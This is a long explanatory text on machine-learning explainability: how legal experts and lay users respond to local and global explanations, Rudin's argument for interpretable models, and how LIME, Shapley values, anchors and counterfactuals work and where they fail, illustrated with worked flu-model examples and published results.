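The legal experts in State and colleagues' study preferred local explanations, though without much enthusiasm. The researchers contacted about thirty GDPR specialists. Nine completed a questionnaire in the role of a bank's legal adviser, and the researchers also held six interviews. The imaginary bank's model combined many decision trees and was right about 81.5% of the time. Every participant saw a global explanation, a chart of how much each feature contributed on average. Each also saw two of three local explanations: a chart of contributions for one applicant, altered versions of the application that the model would have accepted, and a pair of if-then rules.

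Participants complained that the global chart contained nothing about the customer's own case, and some found it completely unhelpful for understanding the decision. But most participants also found the local explanations hard to understand or incomplete. They generally thought the local chart was inadequate for checking whether a decision was lawful and fair. One participant said the altered applications would please customers, who would learn how to improve their chances, but did not help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. When State and colleagues raised the choice between local and global explanations in the interviews, the two participants who gave a preference wanted both.

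The reactions of nine selected experts to one chart are too little evidence to conclude that global explanations are unhelpful in general. The chart itself may have been part of the problem, since several participants asked for plain text.

Sivaprasad and colleagues did use plain text, and most of their participants preferred the global version. They recruited 50 people online, excluded one for rushing, and showed the rest predictions about heart disease. The local explanation was the patient's path through a decision tree, as in Mr Bender's case. The global explanation listed all the rules for "high risk" and stated which applied to the patient. Participants rated each explanation, then selected the features they thought mattered in the model. All scores in the table range from 0 to 1.

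| Explanation | Completeness rating | Understandability rating | Error in selecting features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, smaller tree | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Global, smaller tree | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Local, larger tree | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Global, larger tree | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

The overall ratings of local and global explanations were almost the same, and the differences were not statistically significant. The preference for global explanations appeared only when Sivaprasad and colleagues sorted participants into three groups by how similar their responses were. Sixteen people strongly preferred global explanations, another 22 rated them highest but with much weaker preferences, and the other 11 strongly preferred local ones. More than 80% of participants were aged 30 or under, so few had much personal reason to worry about heart disease.

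Participants made more mistakes after reading global explanations than after local ones, even though they rated the global explanations as no harder to understand. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the correct answer included every feature in the tree for a global explanation but only the features on the patient's path for a local one. Still, an average error of 0.30 for a tree with ten leaves suggests that people can like a full account of a model without understanding it.

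The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. The legal experts rejected a global explanation that left out the customer's case, whereas the "global" explanation in the heart study included the patient's own rule. The understandability rating in the heart study also measured whether participants thought they knew how the model would behave for another patient, which concerns the model more than a single decision. Neither study gives a reason to leave out the individual explanation, and both suggest that some people also want the general rules.

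### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that institutions should avoid black boxes for important decisions instead of explaining their outputs afterwards. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a model people can read in full is often just as accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful features such as age or number of previous offences. Her best-known example is a short list of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years:

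1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three previous offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This list was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida, as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use and whose formula is secret. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was right only about 65% of the time on data from the same county, and that a model with just two inputs did equally well. The second finding supports Rudin's claim that the extra complexity achieved nothing.

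With a list this short, the choice between local and global explanations hardly matters. A defendant can read all the rules, see which one applied to him and check his age and record. Carrillo and colleagues likewise write that anyone who can interpret a whole model can also explain a single prediction.

Rudin argues that such models are likely to exist because a dataset often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. She also argues that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful, because if it matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the original model. This second argument applies to a simple model meant to imitate a complex one everywhere, but not to local explanations in general. The path of 10 tests that led to a patient's prediction explains it perfectly faithfully and is still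 far shorter than the tree. Rudin's worry still applies to neural networks, which have no such path to read.

One reply to Rudin is that her evidence comes mostly from tables of meaningful features. She believes readable models are possible for images too, and has helped develop some that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. But nobody has produced a short list of rules that can answer open-ended questions as a language model does.

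Another reply is that a model can be readable in principle but too long for anyone to read. A tree with 1,024 leaves is an example, and participants in the heart study already struggled with ten. State and colleagues note that ordinary users may need explanations even of models that experts classify as interpretable. A readable model still has an advantage in that case, because the local explanation can come directly from the model rather than from an approximation.

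There is also disagreement about the drawbacks of readable models. CERRE warns that requiring explanations can push developers towards rule-based models even when other models predict better, and it is particularly concerned about fraud detection systems. Rudin accepts that readable models can take more effort and expertise to build, and that companies have less to sell if anyone can copy their rules onto paper. A readable model that was one percentage point less accurate would make ten more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients, but it could still be the better choice if doctors caught more than ten additional errors because they could follow it.

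Rudin's advice is mainly useful to the people who build and buy models. A doctor usually has to work with the model her hospital installed, and a loan applicant has no say in what the bank uses. If the model is a neural network, the reasons they receive will normally come from a post-hoc explanation.

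## How LIME and related methods explain one prediction

A doctor can't read the reasons for a prediction from a neural network as she could from a decision tree, so a post-hoc method has to find them by experiment. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) changes the patient's record in many small ways, runs the model on each changed record, and fits a simple model to the results. This *surrogate model* imitates the complex one, but only for records similar to this patient's. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME only needs to be able to run the model, so it works even if the owner keeps the formula secret.

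### LIME step by step

Ribeiro and colleagues designed the procedure for text, images and tables alike:

1. Split the input into parts that a person can read. For a film review these are the words, even if the model itself converts words into long lists of numbers. For a photograph they are *superpixels*, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. For a patient they could be symptoms. LIME writes the case as a list of ones, one for each part.
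2. Make altered copies by switching parts off at random, which changes some of the ones to zeros. In the blog post *LIME* (2016), Ribeiro uses the sentence "I hate this movie", which yields copies such as "I hate movie" and "I movie". In a photograph, LIME turns the missing patches grey.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the probability it gives to the class in question.
4. Give each copy a weight that depends on how close it is to the original, so that a copy with one missing word counts for more than a copy with ten.
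5. Choose the K parts that best account for the changes in the model's output, where K is small enough for someone to read the result.
6. Fit a linear model to those K parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In step 2, LIME first picks at random how many parts to keep, with every number equally likely, and then picks at random which ones. Tossing a coin for each part would nearly always remove about half of them. With ten symptoms, coin tosses would keep exactly nine only about once in 100 tries, whereas LIME does so about once in ten.

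Step 5 is necessary because there are too many combinations to try. A review with 50 different words contains almost 16 million possible sets of six. LIME uses the *Lasso*, a form of linear regression with a penalty on the total size of the coefficients. As the penalty increases, more coefficients become exactly zero, and LIME chooses a penalty that leaves K nonzero coefficients. It then refits the weights of those K parts without the penalty, which would make them too small.

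LIME's running time depends on how fast the model runs and how many copies LIME makes, not on the size of the training data. In 2016, using 5,000 copies, LIME took less than three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees. Explaining a prediction by Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

When a model chooses between several classes, LIME explains each one separately. Ribeiro and colleagues showed Inception a photograph containing an acoustic guitar, and it gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. The explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which looks much the same on both instruments. They say this kind of explanation increases trust in the classifier because it shows that the model behaved reasonably even though its top answer was wrong. The explanation is a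 reason to think better of the model, but someone who needed to know which kind of guitar was pictured should have trusted this prediction less after seeing it.

### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of a case $x$ as the simple model $g$ that achieves the minimum in

$$\min_{g \in G}\;\bigl[\,\Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x)\,\bigr].$$

Here $f$ is the black-box model, and $f(x)$ is the probability it assigns to one class. $G$ is a family of simple models, in this case linear ones, and $g$ is any member. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ approximates $f$ near $x$, and $\pi_x$ defines what counts as near. $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for the complexity of $g$.

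LIME limits the surrogate to at most K non-zero weights by setting $\Omega$ to zero for a surrogate within that limit and to infinity for one that exceeds it. It chooses the K parts with the Lasso, an approximation that doesn't always find the best set.

The measure of imitation is a weighted squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z' \in \mathcal{Z}} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2.$$

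$\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of altered copies. Each copy appears in two forms: $z'$ is its list of ones and zeros, which the surrogate uses, and $z$ is the same copy in the form that the black box needs, such as an actual sentence. For each copy, LIME takes the difference between the two models' outputs, squares it, and multiplies it by the copy's weight. The weight comes from an exponential kernel:

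$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

$D(x,z)$ is the distance between the original and the copy, and $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood. An unaltered copy has a distance of 0 and a weight of 1. At a distance of $\sigma$ the weight is about 0.37, and at $2\sigma$ it is about 0.02. Distant copies count almost as much as near ones when $\sigma$ is large, and almost only the least altered copies count when it is small.

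### A worked example

Suppose a model gives flu a probability of 0.8 if a patient has both a sneeze and a headache, and 0.2 otherwise. The doctor's patient has both. There are only four possible versions of the record, so LIME can try each of them once instead of sampling, and with two symptoms there is no need for the Lasso. Suppose also that each absent symptom multiplies a copy's weight by $q$, a number between 0 and 1. (This is the exponential kernel if $D^2$ is the number of absent symptoms, with $q = e^{-1/\sigma^2}$.)

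| Sneeze | Headache | Model's output | Weight of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.8 | $1$ |
| Yes | No | 0.2 | $q$ |
| No | Yes | 0.2 | $q$ |
| No | No | 0.2 | $q^2$ |

The surrogate has the form $g = w_0 + w_1 \cdot \text{sneeze} + w_2 \cdot \text{headache}$, where each symptom is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Because the weights multiply, the two symptoms are uncorrelated in the weighted data. The best coefficient for the sneeze is then just its average effect with and without a headache. If the patient has a headache, adding a sneeze raises the output by 0.6. If she doesn't, it changes nothing. The copies with a headache count for 1 and those without count for $q$, so

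$$w_1 = \frac{1 \times 0.6 + q \times 0}{1 + q} = \frac{0.6}{1+q}.$$

The headache gets the same weight by the same argument, and the constant works out as $w_0 = 0.2 - 0.6/(1+q)^2$.

| $q$ | Width $\sigma$ | Weight of each symptom | Surrogate, both symptoms | Surrogate, one symptom | Surrogate, neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlimited | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.33 | −0.07 |
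| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.25 | −0.30 |
| *The model itself* | | | *0.80* | *0.20* | *0.20* |

As $q$ approaches 0, the weight of each symptom approaches 0.6. Every row uses the same model and patient, and LIME's calculation is correct in each, but the weight of the sneeze can be almost anything between 0.3 and 0.6. In a very small neighbourhood, the weight is close to the effect of removing only the sneeze. In a wide one, it is an average that includes patients without a headache, for whom the sneeze makes no difference. A doctor who sees only "sneeze: 0.4" can't tell how much the weight reflects the sneeze's effect for her patient and how much it reflects the averaging over other patients.

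She can test the weights, though, by removing the parts and running the model again. Ribeiro's blog post does this for a newsgroup message that a classifier assigned to atheism with probability 0.57. The words "Host" and "NNTP" had weights of 0.14 and 0.12, so deleting both should have left $0.57 - 0.14 - 0.12 = 0.31$, and the model's output was close to that. The flu model's weights fail this test. With $q = 0.5$, they imply that removing both symptoms would lower the probability from 0.8 to 0, but it falls only to 0.2. With $q$ near 0, they correctly imply that removing one symptom gives about 0.2, but they also imply that removing both gives −0.4, which can't be a probability.

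The reason is that the two symptoms matter only in combination, and a linear model has to give each of them a separate share.

### Shapley values

A *Shapley value* divides credit for a joint result. Lloyd Shapley used it in game theory in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied it to models under the name SHAP. The method starts from a baseline and adds the parts of the input one at a time, crediting each part with the resulting change in the output. The credit can depend on the order, so the method averages each part's credit over every possible order.

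Take a patient with neither symptom as the baseline, where the flu model's output is 0.2. If the sneeze comes first, it changes nothing, and the headache then raises the output by 0.6. If the headache comes first, the sneeze gets the 0.6. Each symptom therefore has a Shapley value of $(0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.3$. In general, for part $i$ out of $M$ parts,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

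The sum covers every set $S$ of parts that leaves out $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of parts in $S$. $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the parts in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$. In the flu example, the sneeze has two such sets, the empty set and the headache alone, and the fraction is one half for each.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only linear attributions with three properties, once someone has decided what it means for a part to be absent:

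- Local accuracy: the values and the baseline add up to the model's output. Here $0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.8$.
- Missingness: a part that is absent from the case gets no credit.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a part contributes more, or just as much, whatever else is present, the part's value doesn't fall.

LIME with $q = 1$ also gives each symptom 0.3, but its constant is 0.05, so the total is 0.65 instead of 0.8.

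#### The same regression with other weights

LIME and Shapley values are more closely related than their definitions suggest. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it has no complexity penalty and gives a copy with $k$ of the $M$ parts present the weight

$$\pi = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)},$$

where $\binom{M}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ parts out of $M$. The weight is infinite when all the parts are present or none are, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at both ends. In the flu example, that fixes the constant at 0.2 and the sum of the two weights at 0.6, and the symptoms share it equally. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) notes that other weightings of the same regression also lead to recognisable quantities. If all copies count equally, for example, the coefficients are Banzhaf values, which researchers first used to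 measure voting power.

This weighting is not local in LIME's sense. With ten parts, a copy that keeps only one gets the same weight as a copy that keeps nine. Under LIME with $q = 0.5$, the copy with nine parts would get 256 times as much weight.

The choice of kernel can reverse the sign of an explanation. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016) describes a model that gives a sickness score of 5 to patients with only a fever or only a cough, 2 to patients with both, and 0 to patients with neither. A fever therefore raises the score by 5 in a patient without a cough and lowers it by 3 in a patient with one. For a patient with both symptoms, the fever's Shapley value is the plain average of these effects, $(5 - 3)/2 = 1$. LIME's regression gives a weighted average, $(5q - 3)/(1 + q)$, where $q$ is the weight on the first effect relative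 to the second. This average is 1 at $q = 1$ but −0.33 at $q = 0.5$, so the fever counts as evidence of sickness in a wide neighbourhood and as evidence against it in a narrow one. Both results make sense because they weight the same two effects differently. In the same paper, some estimated effects for a decision tree that used ten features also changed direction depending on the kernel.

Lundberg and Lee also asked people online to divide the sickness score between the two symptoms. The answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with LIME's weights. The same was true for a story about three men who earned money according to the best score any of them achieved. These results are good evidence that Shapley values match how people share out credit. But the participants understood the model and were only asked to share out credit, so their answers don't establish that Shapley values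 would better help a doctor decide whether to trust a diagnosis.

#### The choice of baseline

Suppose the baseline is an average patient instead of one without symptoms. Half of all patients sneeze, one in five has a headache, and the two are unrelated. If the method knows nothing about a patient, the flu model's average output is $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.26$. It is 0.32 for patients who sneeze and 0.5 for patients with a headache. The Shapley values are now

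$$\phi_{\text{sneeze}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.32 - 0.26) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 - 0.5) = 0.18,$$

$$\phi_{\text{headache}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 - 0.26) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 - 0.32) = 0.36.$$

The model treats the headache and the sneeze identically, but the headache gets twice as much credit because fewer patients have headaches. This is sensible if the doctor wants to know what sets her patient apart, but it would mislead her if she took it to mean that the model relies more on headaches.

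When features tend to occur together, as fever and chills do, someone also has to decide whether removing one should change what the method assumes about the other. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say that every method of this kind depends on choices about baselines, neighbourhoods and what it means for a feature to be absent. They propose a checklist for researchers to report these choices with their results. It would be useful for doctors to see the choices too, since "0.36 compared with the average patient" is more informative than "0.36" alone.

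Shapley values are useful for accounting for the whole difference between a prediction and a baseline. For example, a lender could use them to rank the principal reasons it has to give an applicant for a refusal. They are less useful for finding out how the prediction would change if one input turned out to be wrong. In the flu example, the sneeze has a Shapley value of 0.3, but removing it lowers the probability by 0.6.

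### Anchors

An *anchor* is a rule that determines the model's output, whatever the rest of the input contains. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin developed anchors because of a weakness they saw in LIME, their earlier method. As they explain in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a LIME explanation can be accurate near a case, but the reader can't tell how far "near" extends.

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes a model that judges whether sentences are positive or negative. LIME's explanation for "This movie is not bad" gives the word "not" a positive weight. A reader might then wrongly expect "not" to count as positive in another sentence, such as one containing "not good". The anchor for the first sentence is the rule that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the model almost always returns "positive". The reader can see that this rule doesn't apply to a sentence containing only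 one of those words.

The flu model has to return a definite answer before it can have an anchor, so suppose it reports "flu" when the probability is above 0.5. Suppose also that each symptom is present in half of the altered records, independently of the other. Two numbers describe a rule:

- *Precision* is the share of records matching the rule for which the model gives the same answer as for the original patient. "Sneeze" has a precision of 50%, because only half of the matching records include a headache. "Sneeze and headache" has a precision of 100%.
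- *Coverage* is the share of all altered records that match the rule. It is 50% for "sneeze" and 25% for "sneeze and headache".

A rule $A$ that the original case $x$ satisfies is an anchor if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}(z \mid A)}\bigl[\mathbb{1}_{f(x) = f(z)}\bigr] \geq \tau.$$

$\mathcal{D}(z \mid A)$ is the distribution of altered records $z$ that match the rule, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the model gives $z$ and $x$ the same answer and 0 otherwise, so the left side is the rule's precision. The threshold $\tau$ is 95% in the 2018 paper, so "sneeze and headache" is an anchor and "sneeze" is not.

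The search for an anchor starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. For each candidate rule, the program generates matching records, runs the model on them and estimates the rule's precision. It draws most of its samples for the candidates whose precision is hardest to tell apart and keeps the ten best at each stage. Of the rules that meet the precision threshold, it returns the one with the greatest coverage. Because the precision is an estimate, the rule is guaranteed to meet the threshold only with a probability of at least 95%. The search can take minutes, and *MAnchors* (2025) describes how to speed it up by reusing rules from earlier explanations.

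Anchors also depend on how the program generates the altered records. If 96% of the altered records with a sneeze also had a headache, "sneeze" alone would pass the threshold. The doctor might conclude that the headache was irrelevant, even though the model would not have predicted flu without it.

An anchor helps the doctor anticipate the model's answers for other patients and shows her which facts to check. If a sneeze and a headache are enough for the model's prediction, re-examining her patient's temperature won't change the output, but asking again about the headache might. Anchors can also expose a model that is right for a bad reason. In *Nothing Else Matters*, a model that answered questions about photographs had the single word "What" as an anchor. Someone who asked only about the banana in one picture would have had no reason to be suspicious, but the model answered "banana" to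 about 95% of questions containing "What" for that picture, including one about what the ground was made of.

#### How well people use them

The 2018 paper tested whether 26 students with some training in machine learning could predict a model's output for new cases, with the option to answer "I don't know". One model used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After seeing one LIME explanation, the students made a prediction in 89% of cases and were right in 68% of those. After seeing one anchor, they made a prediction in only 43% of cases but were right every time. Out of 100 cases, that is roughly 61 right and 28 wrong with LIME, and 43 right and none wrong with anchors. Students also took less than half as long per prediction with anchors.

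Anchors were not always better. After seeing one explanation of a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested, both groups correctly predicted the model's output about 98% of the time. With two explanations of the income model, the LIME users were slightly more accurate, at 90% compared with 87%. But LIME's results varied much more, and the students did worse with a LIME explanation than with none for one of two photographs. The study measured whether people could predict what a model would do, not whether they could tell if it was right.

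The main drawback of anchors is that they can become very narrow in borderline cases. The income model gave one man a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000, and the anchor for this prediction needed nine of the twelve facts in his record, including his country, race, age group and occupation. A rule that narrow applies to almost no one else. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be more informative here, although readers could still apply it too widely. The long anchor can still help someone deciding about this man, because it shows that almost any change to his record would have changed the prediction.

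### Counterfactuals

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For the patient with both symptoms, one counterfactual is: "Without the sneeze, the probability of flu would have been 0.2." Formally, a program searches for the altered input $x'$ that is closest to $x$ among those for which the model gives a different answer:

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \leq 0.5.$$

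Here $d$ measures the size of the change, and 0.5 is again the point below which the model no longer reports flu.

The doctor can verify a counterfactual by running the model once on the altered record, without relying on a surrogate that might be inaccurate or an average over other patients. If she learns that the patient sneezes because of hay fever, she can see from the counterfactual that the model no longer supports the diagnosis. LIME's weight of 0.4 would have suggested a probability of 0.4, twice the true figure.

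Counterfactuals also suit people who want a different decision, such as the customer in the Dun & Bradstreet case. But a prediction often has more than one counterfactual. Without the headache, the patient would also have had a probability of 0.2, and a doctor who saw only the counterfactual about the sneeze might think the headache was unimportant. With more features, the program has to choose between many changes, and which ones count as small depends on how it measures size. A change of five years in age may be "smaller" than a change of €500 in income, but the applicant can't change their age.

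As with Mr Bender's drinking, a change that alters the model's output may not make the patient any healthier. Sarpong and Commey similarly warn that feature attributions measure how the output depends on the inputs, not what would happen if someone intervened in the world.

### When two models get the same explanation

The differences between these methods matter most when a doctor doubts one of the facts behind a prediction. Suppose a second flu model gives a probability of 0.8 if the patient has a sneeze, a headache, or both, and 0.2 otherwise. For a patient with both symptoms, the two models give the same prediction.

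| Method | First model (both symptoms needed) | Second model (either is enough) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, $q = 1$ | 0.3 each | 0.3 each |
| LIME, $q = 0.5$ | 0.4 each | 0.2 each |
| LIME, $q$ near 0 | almost 0.6 each | almost 0 each |
| Shapley values, no symptoms as baseline | 0.3 each | 0.3 each |
| Anchor | sneeze and headache | sneeze alone, or headache alone |
| Counterfactual | remove either symptom | remove both symptoms |

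If the sneeze turns out to be hay fever, the first model's probability of flu falls to 0.2 and the second model's stays at 0.8. The Shapley values are the same for both models, so they don't show the doctor which will happen, but the anchor and the counterfactual do. LIME distinguishes the models if the neighbourhood is narrow, but its explanation of the second is then strange, because neither symptom seems to matter. Removing either one makes no difference while the other remains.

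The Shapley values are still correct, since the two symptoms do share the credit equally in both models. A doctor who wants to know whether the prediction would hold if she were wrong about one symptom should ask for a counterfactual, or change the record and run the model again. With fifty features she won't know which changes to try, but the weights from LIME or SHAP can help her choose.

### Tests of LIME on single predictions

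For real models, the correct weight of each feature is unknown, so Ribeiro and colleagues began with models simple enough for them to know which features mattered. They trained models to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, using 1,600 reviews of each kind for training and 400 for testing. Two of the models, a logistic regression and a decision tree, used at most ten words for any review. LIME then explained each test prediction with ten words, using 15,000 altered copies of the review, and the researchers counted how many of the words the model had used appeared in the explanation.

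LIME found more than 90% of them on average, for both models and both sets of reviews. A *greedy* method, which repeatedly removed the most influential word until the prediction changed, did much worse on decision trees. Removing one word often has no effect on a tree, as with the second flu model, which gave the method little basis for choosing which word to remove. A method called Parzen, which fits one smooth approximation to the whole model and then takes its slopes at a given review, also missed many of the words.

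This is a good result, but recall measures only whether the right words appear. If a tree used four words for a review, an explanation could list those four and six irrelevant ones and still have a recall of 100%. Recall also ignores the size of the weights. In the first flu example, LIME would score 100% at every value of $q$, even though the weights vary from 0.3 to almost 0.6. The models were also simple by design, whereas people mainly need LIME for complex ones.

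#### Simulated users

The next test asked whether explanations could help someone decide which predictions to trust. Ribeiro and colleagues used programs in place of people:

1. They marked a random 25% of the features as untrustworthy, to stand for things like message headers or patient ID numbers.
2. They removed all the untrustworthy words from a test review and ran the black-box model again. If its prediction changed, they labelled the original prediction untrustworthy, and otherwise trustworthy.
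3. The simulated user saw only the explanation. With LIME or Parzen, it subtracted the weights of any untrustworthy words in the explanation and distrusted the prediction if the surrogate's answer changed. With the greedy method or a random list of words, which provide no weights, it distrusted the prediction if the explanation contained any untrustworthy word at all.
4. They compared the user's verdicts with the labels and repeated the whole test 100 times.

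The table gives the average F1 scores for trustworthy predictions. F1 combines the share of predictions the user trusted that were trustworthy with the share of trustworthy predictions that the user trusted. It is 100 only if both shares are 100%.

| Reviews and model | Random words | Greedy | Parzen | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, logistic regression | 14.6 | 53.7 | 84.0 | 96.6 |
| Books, nearest neighbours | 14.8 | 47.4 | 87.6 | 94.5 |
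| Books, random forest | 14.7 | 45.0 | 94.3 | 96.2 |
| Books, support vector machine | 14.7 | 53.3 | 92.3 | 96.7 |
| DVDs, logistic regression | 14.2 | 52.4 | 87.0 | 96.6 |
| DVDs, nearest neighbours | 14.3 | 58.1 | 81.7 | 91.8 |
| DVDs, random forest | 14.5 | 46.6 | 94.2 | 96.1 |
| DVDs, support vector machine | 14.4 | 55.1 | 87.3 | 95.6 |

LIME has the highest score in every row, but its large lead over random words and the greedy method is partly due to the rules in step 3. If a quarter of all words are untrustworthy, about 94% of random ten-word lists will contain at least one, and a user following those rules will reject every such list. The comparison with Parzen is fairer because both kinds of user could subtract weights. LIME's lead over Parzen ranges from 1.9 to 12.6 points and is smallest for random forests, which Ribeiro and colleagues considered impossible to interpret without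 a method like LIME.

The test also suits LIME because it counts a prediction as untrustworthy if deleting certain words changes it, and LIME builds its surrogate by deleting words and recording how the prediction changes. High scores therefore show that LIME does what it was designed to do, including for models that nobody could interpret directly, but not that it would do equally well under a different definition of trustworthiness.

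A prediction can count as "trustworthy" in this test and still be wrong. For example, a model can misread a sarcastic review while relying only on sensible words. Under the rules of the test, the simulated user would be right to trust that prediction, but a real reader who followed it would have over-relied on the model.

The simulated users also have abilities that people lack. They know which features are untrustworthy, while a doctor may not realise a feature is spurious, especially if it sounds medically plausible. They subtract the weights correctly every time and can't be tired, in a hurry or swayed by a confident prediction. The experiment therefore shows that LIME's explanations contain enough information to identify most predictions that depend on distrusted words, but only experiments with people can show whether they would use that information.

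### Limits that Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge

LIME can describe a model only in terms of the parts someone chose in step 1. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a model that labels photographs as "retro" if they have a sepia tone. The tone belongs to the whole picture, so an explanation based on which patches are present or absent can't express the rule. LIME will still return weights for the patches, and the user couldn't tell from them that the real reason was missing. The same could happen with a medical model that responds to how quickly a patient's temperature rose, if the explanation includes only the temperature at each visit.

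"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, acknowledges that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case being explained. LIME also samples at random, so explaining the same prediction twice can give different weights.

As a safeguard, they suggest measuring how well the surrogate matches the model on the altered copies and reporting the result to the user. One measure is $R^2$, the share of the weighted variation in the model's output that the surrogate accounts for. In the first flu example it is 67% at $q = 1$, 80% at $q = 0.5$ and 95% at $q = 0.1$. A low score is a useful warning that the weights summarise the model poorly. But the score rises as the neighbourhood shrinks, because the copy with neither symptom, which the surrogate gets most wrong, counts for less. At $q = 0.1$ the fit looks excellent, even though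 the surrogate gives a patient without symptoms a probability of −0.3. Choosing the neighbourhood with the best score would therefore favour explanations of ever smaller changes. Someone has to decide first which changes to the record the doctor cares about, and then check how well the surrogate matches the model on those.

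## When an explanation misdescribes the model

A doctor who runs LIME twice on the same prediction may get two different explanations, because LIME draws new altered copies of the record each time. More computing power can fix this. Other problems come from someone's choice of settings, or from two methods measuring different things. Even if a method worked perfectly, very different models could still share the same explanation of a single case.

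### Different runs, different explanations

Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021) measured how much explanations of the same prediction vary under identical conditions in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*. They explained each prediction 50 times and compared the explanations in pairs, dividing the number of features in both by the number in either. Two explanations with four features each, three of them shared, would score 3/5, or 0.6.

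In one test, a forest of 50 decision trees used ten features to predict whether someone often consumes caffeine. For one person, LIME chose different sets of four features in different runs, while SHAP chose the same four every time. But SHAP's advantage depended on the small number of features. Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every subset of features, which means 1,024 subsets for ten features and 32,768 for fifteen. By default, the standard program uses at most 2,078 subsets for fifteen features, so it estimates the values from a sample. SHAP's explanations also varied on datasets with 15, 30 and 279 features, and Amparore and colleagues conclude that in general it is no more stable than LIME.

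They also checked whether an unstable explanation was a sign of a wrong prediction. They explained 500 predictions about heart risk by neural networks and found that explanations were about as stable for wrong predictions as for right ones. A doctor therefore can't take an unstable explanation as a warning that the diagnosis may be wrong.

Using more altered copies makes LIME more stable. Garreau and von Luxburg proved in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) that LIME's weights for a linear model approach fixed values as the number of copies grows, and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) extends this to other models. The random error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes about four times as many.

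But a stable explanation can still be wrong. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) created data with eight features, the first three of which divided the cases into six groups. Within each group, only three of the eight features determined the right answer. They trained a random forest and ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group, recording the top three features each time. For three of the groups, LIME mostly chose the features that separated the groups and missed the ones that determined the answer within each group.

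In one of those cases, LIME found the right three features after the spread of the altered copies was reduced to a tenth. The forest had evidently learned the local rule, and LIME had missed it by sampling too widely. Taking more copies from the same wide area would only have made LIME choose the wrong features more consistently.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a case in which they consider LIME trustworthy. They trained a forest to imitate COMPAS, the secret program that predicts reoffending. For two high-risk defendants, LIME repeatedly chose the same features, including race, age and number of previous offences. This consistency is unlikely to be due to chance, but LIME could still be making the kind of stable error they had just demonstrated. Even a correct explanation of the forest might not apply to COMPAS, since two models can give similar scores for different reasons.

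### Similar cases, different explanations

An explanation can also change a lot when the input and the prediction barely change. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) made almost invisible changes to a photograph of a bull mastiff. An image classifier gave the correct breed a probability of 0.7308 before the changes and 0.7307 after them, but the heatmaps of the pixels that most influenced the prediction were very different.

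They measured this kind of instability by searching for the nearby input that changes the explanation most for its distance from the original:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\lVert E(x) - E(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}.$$

$E(x)$ is the list of weights in the explanation of $x$, and the double bars denote the size of a difference. This search for the worst case overstates what a user would normally see. But adding ordinary random noise to pictures of handwritten digits still made the explanations vary considerably, and LIME's varied dramatically.

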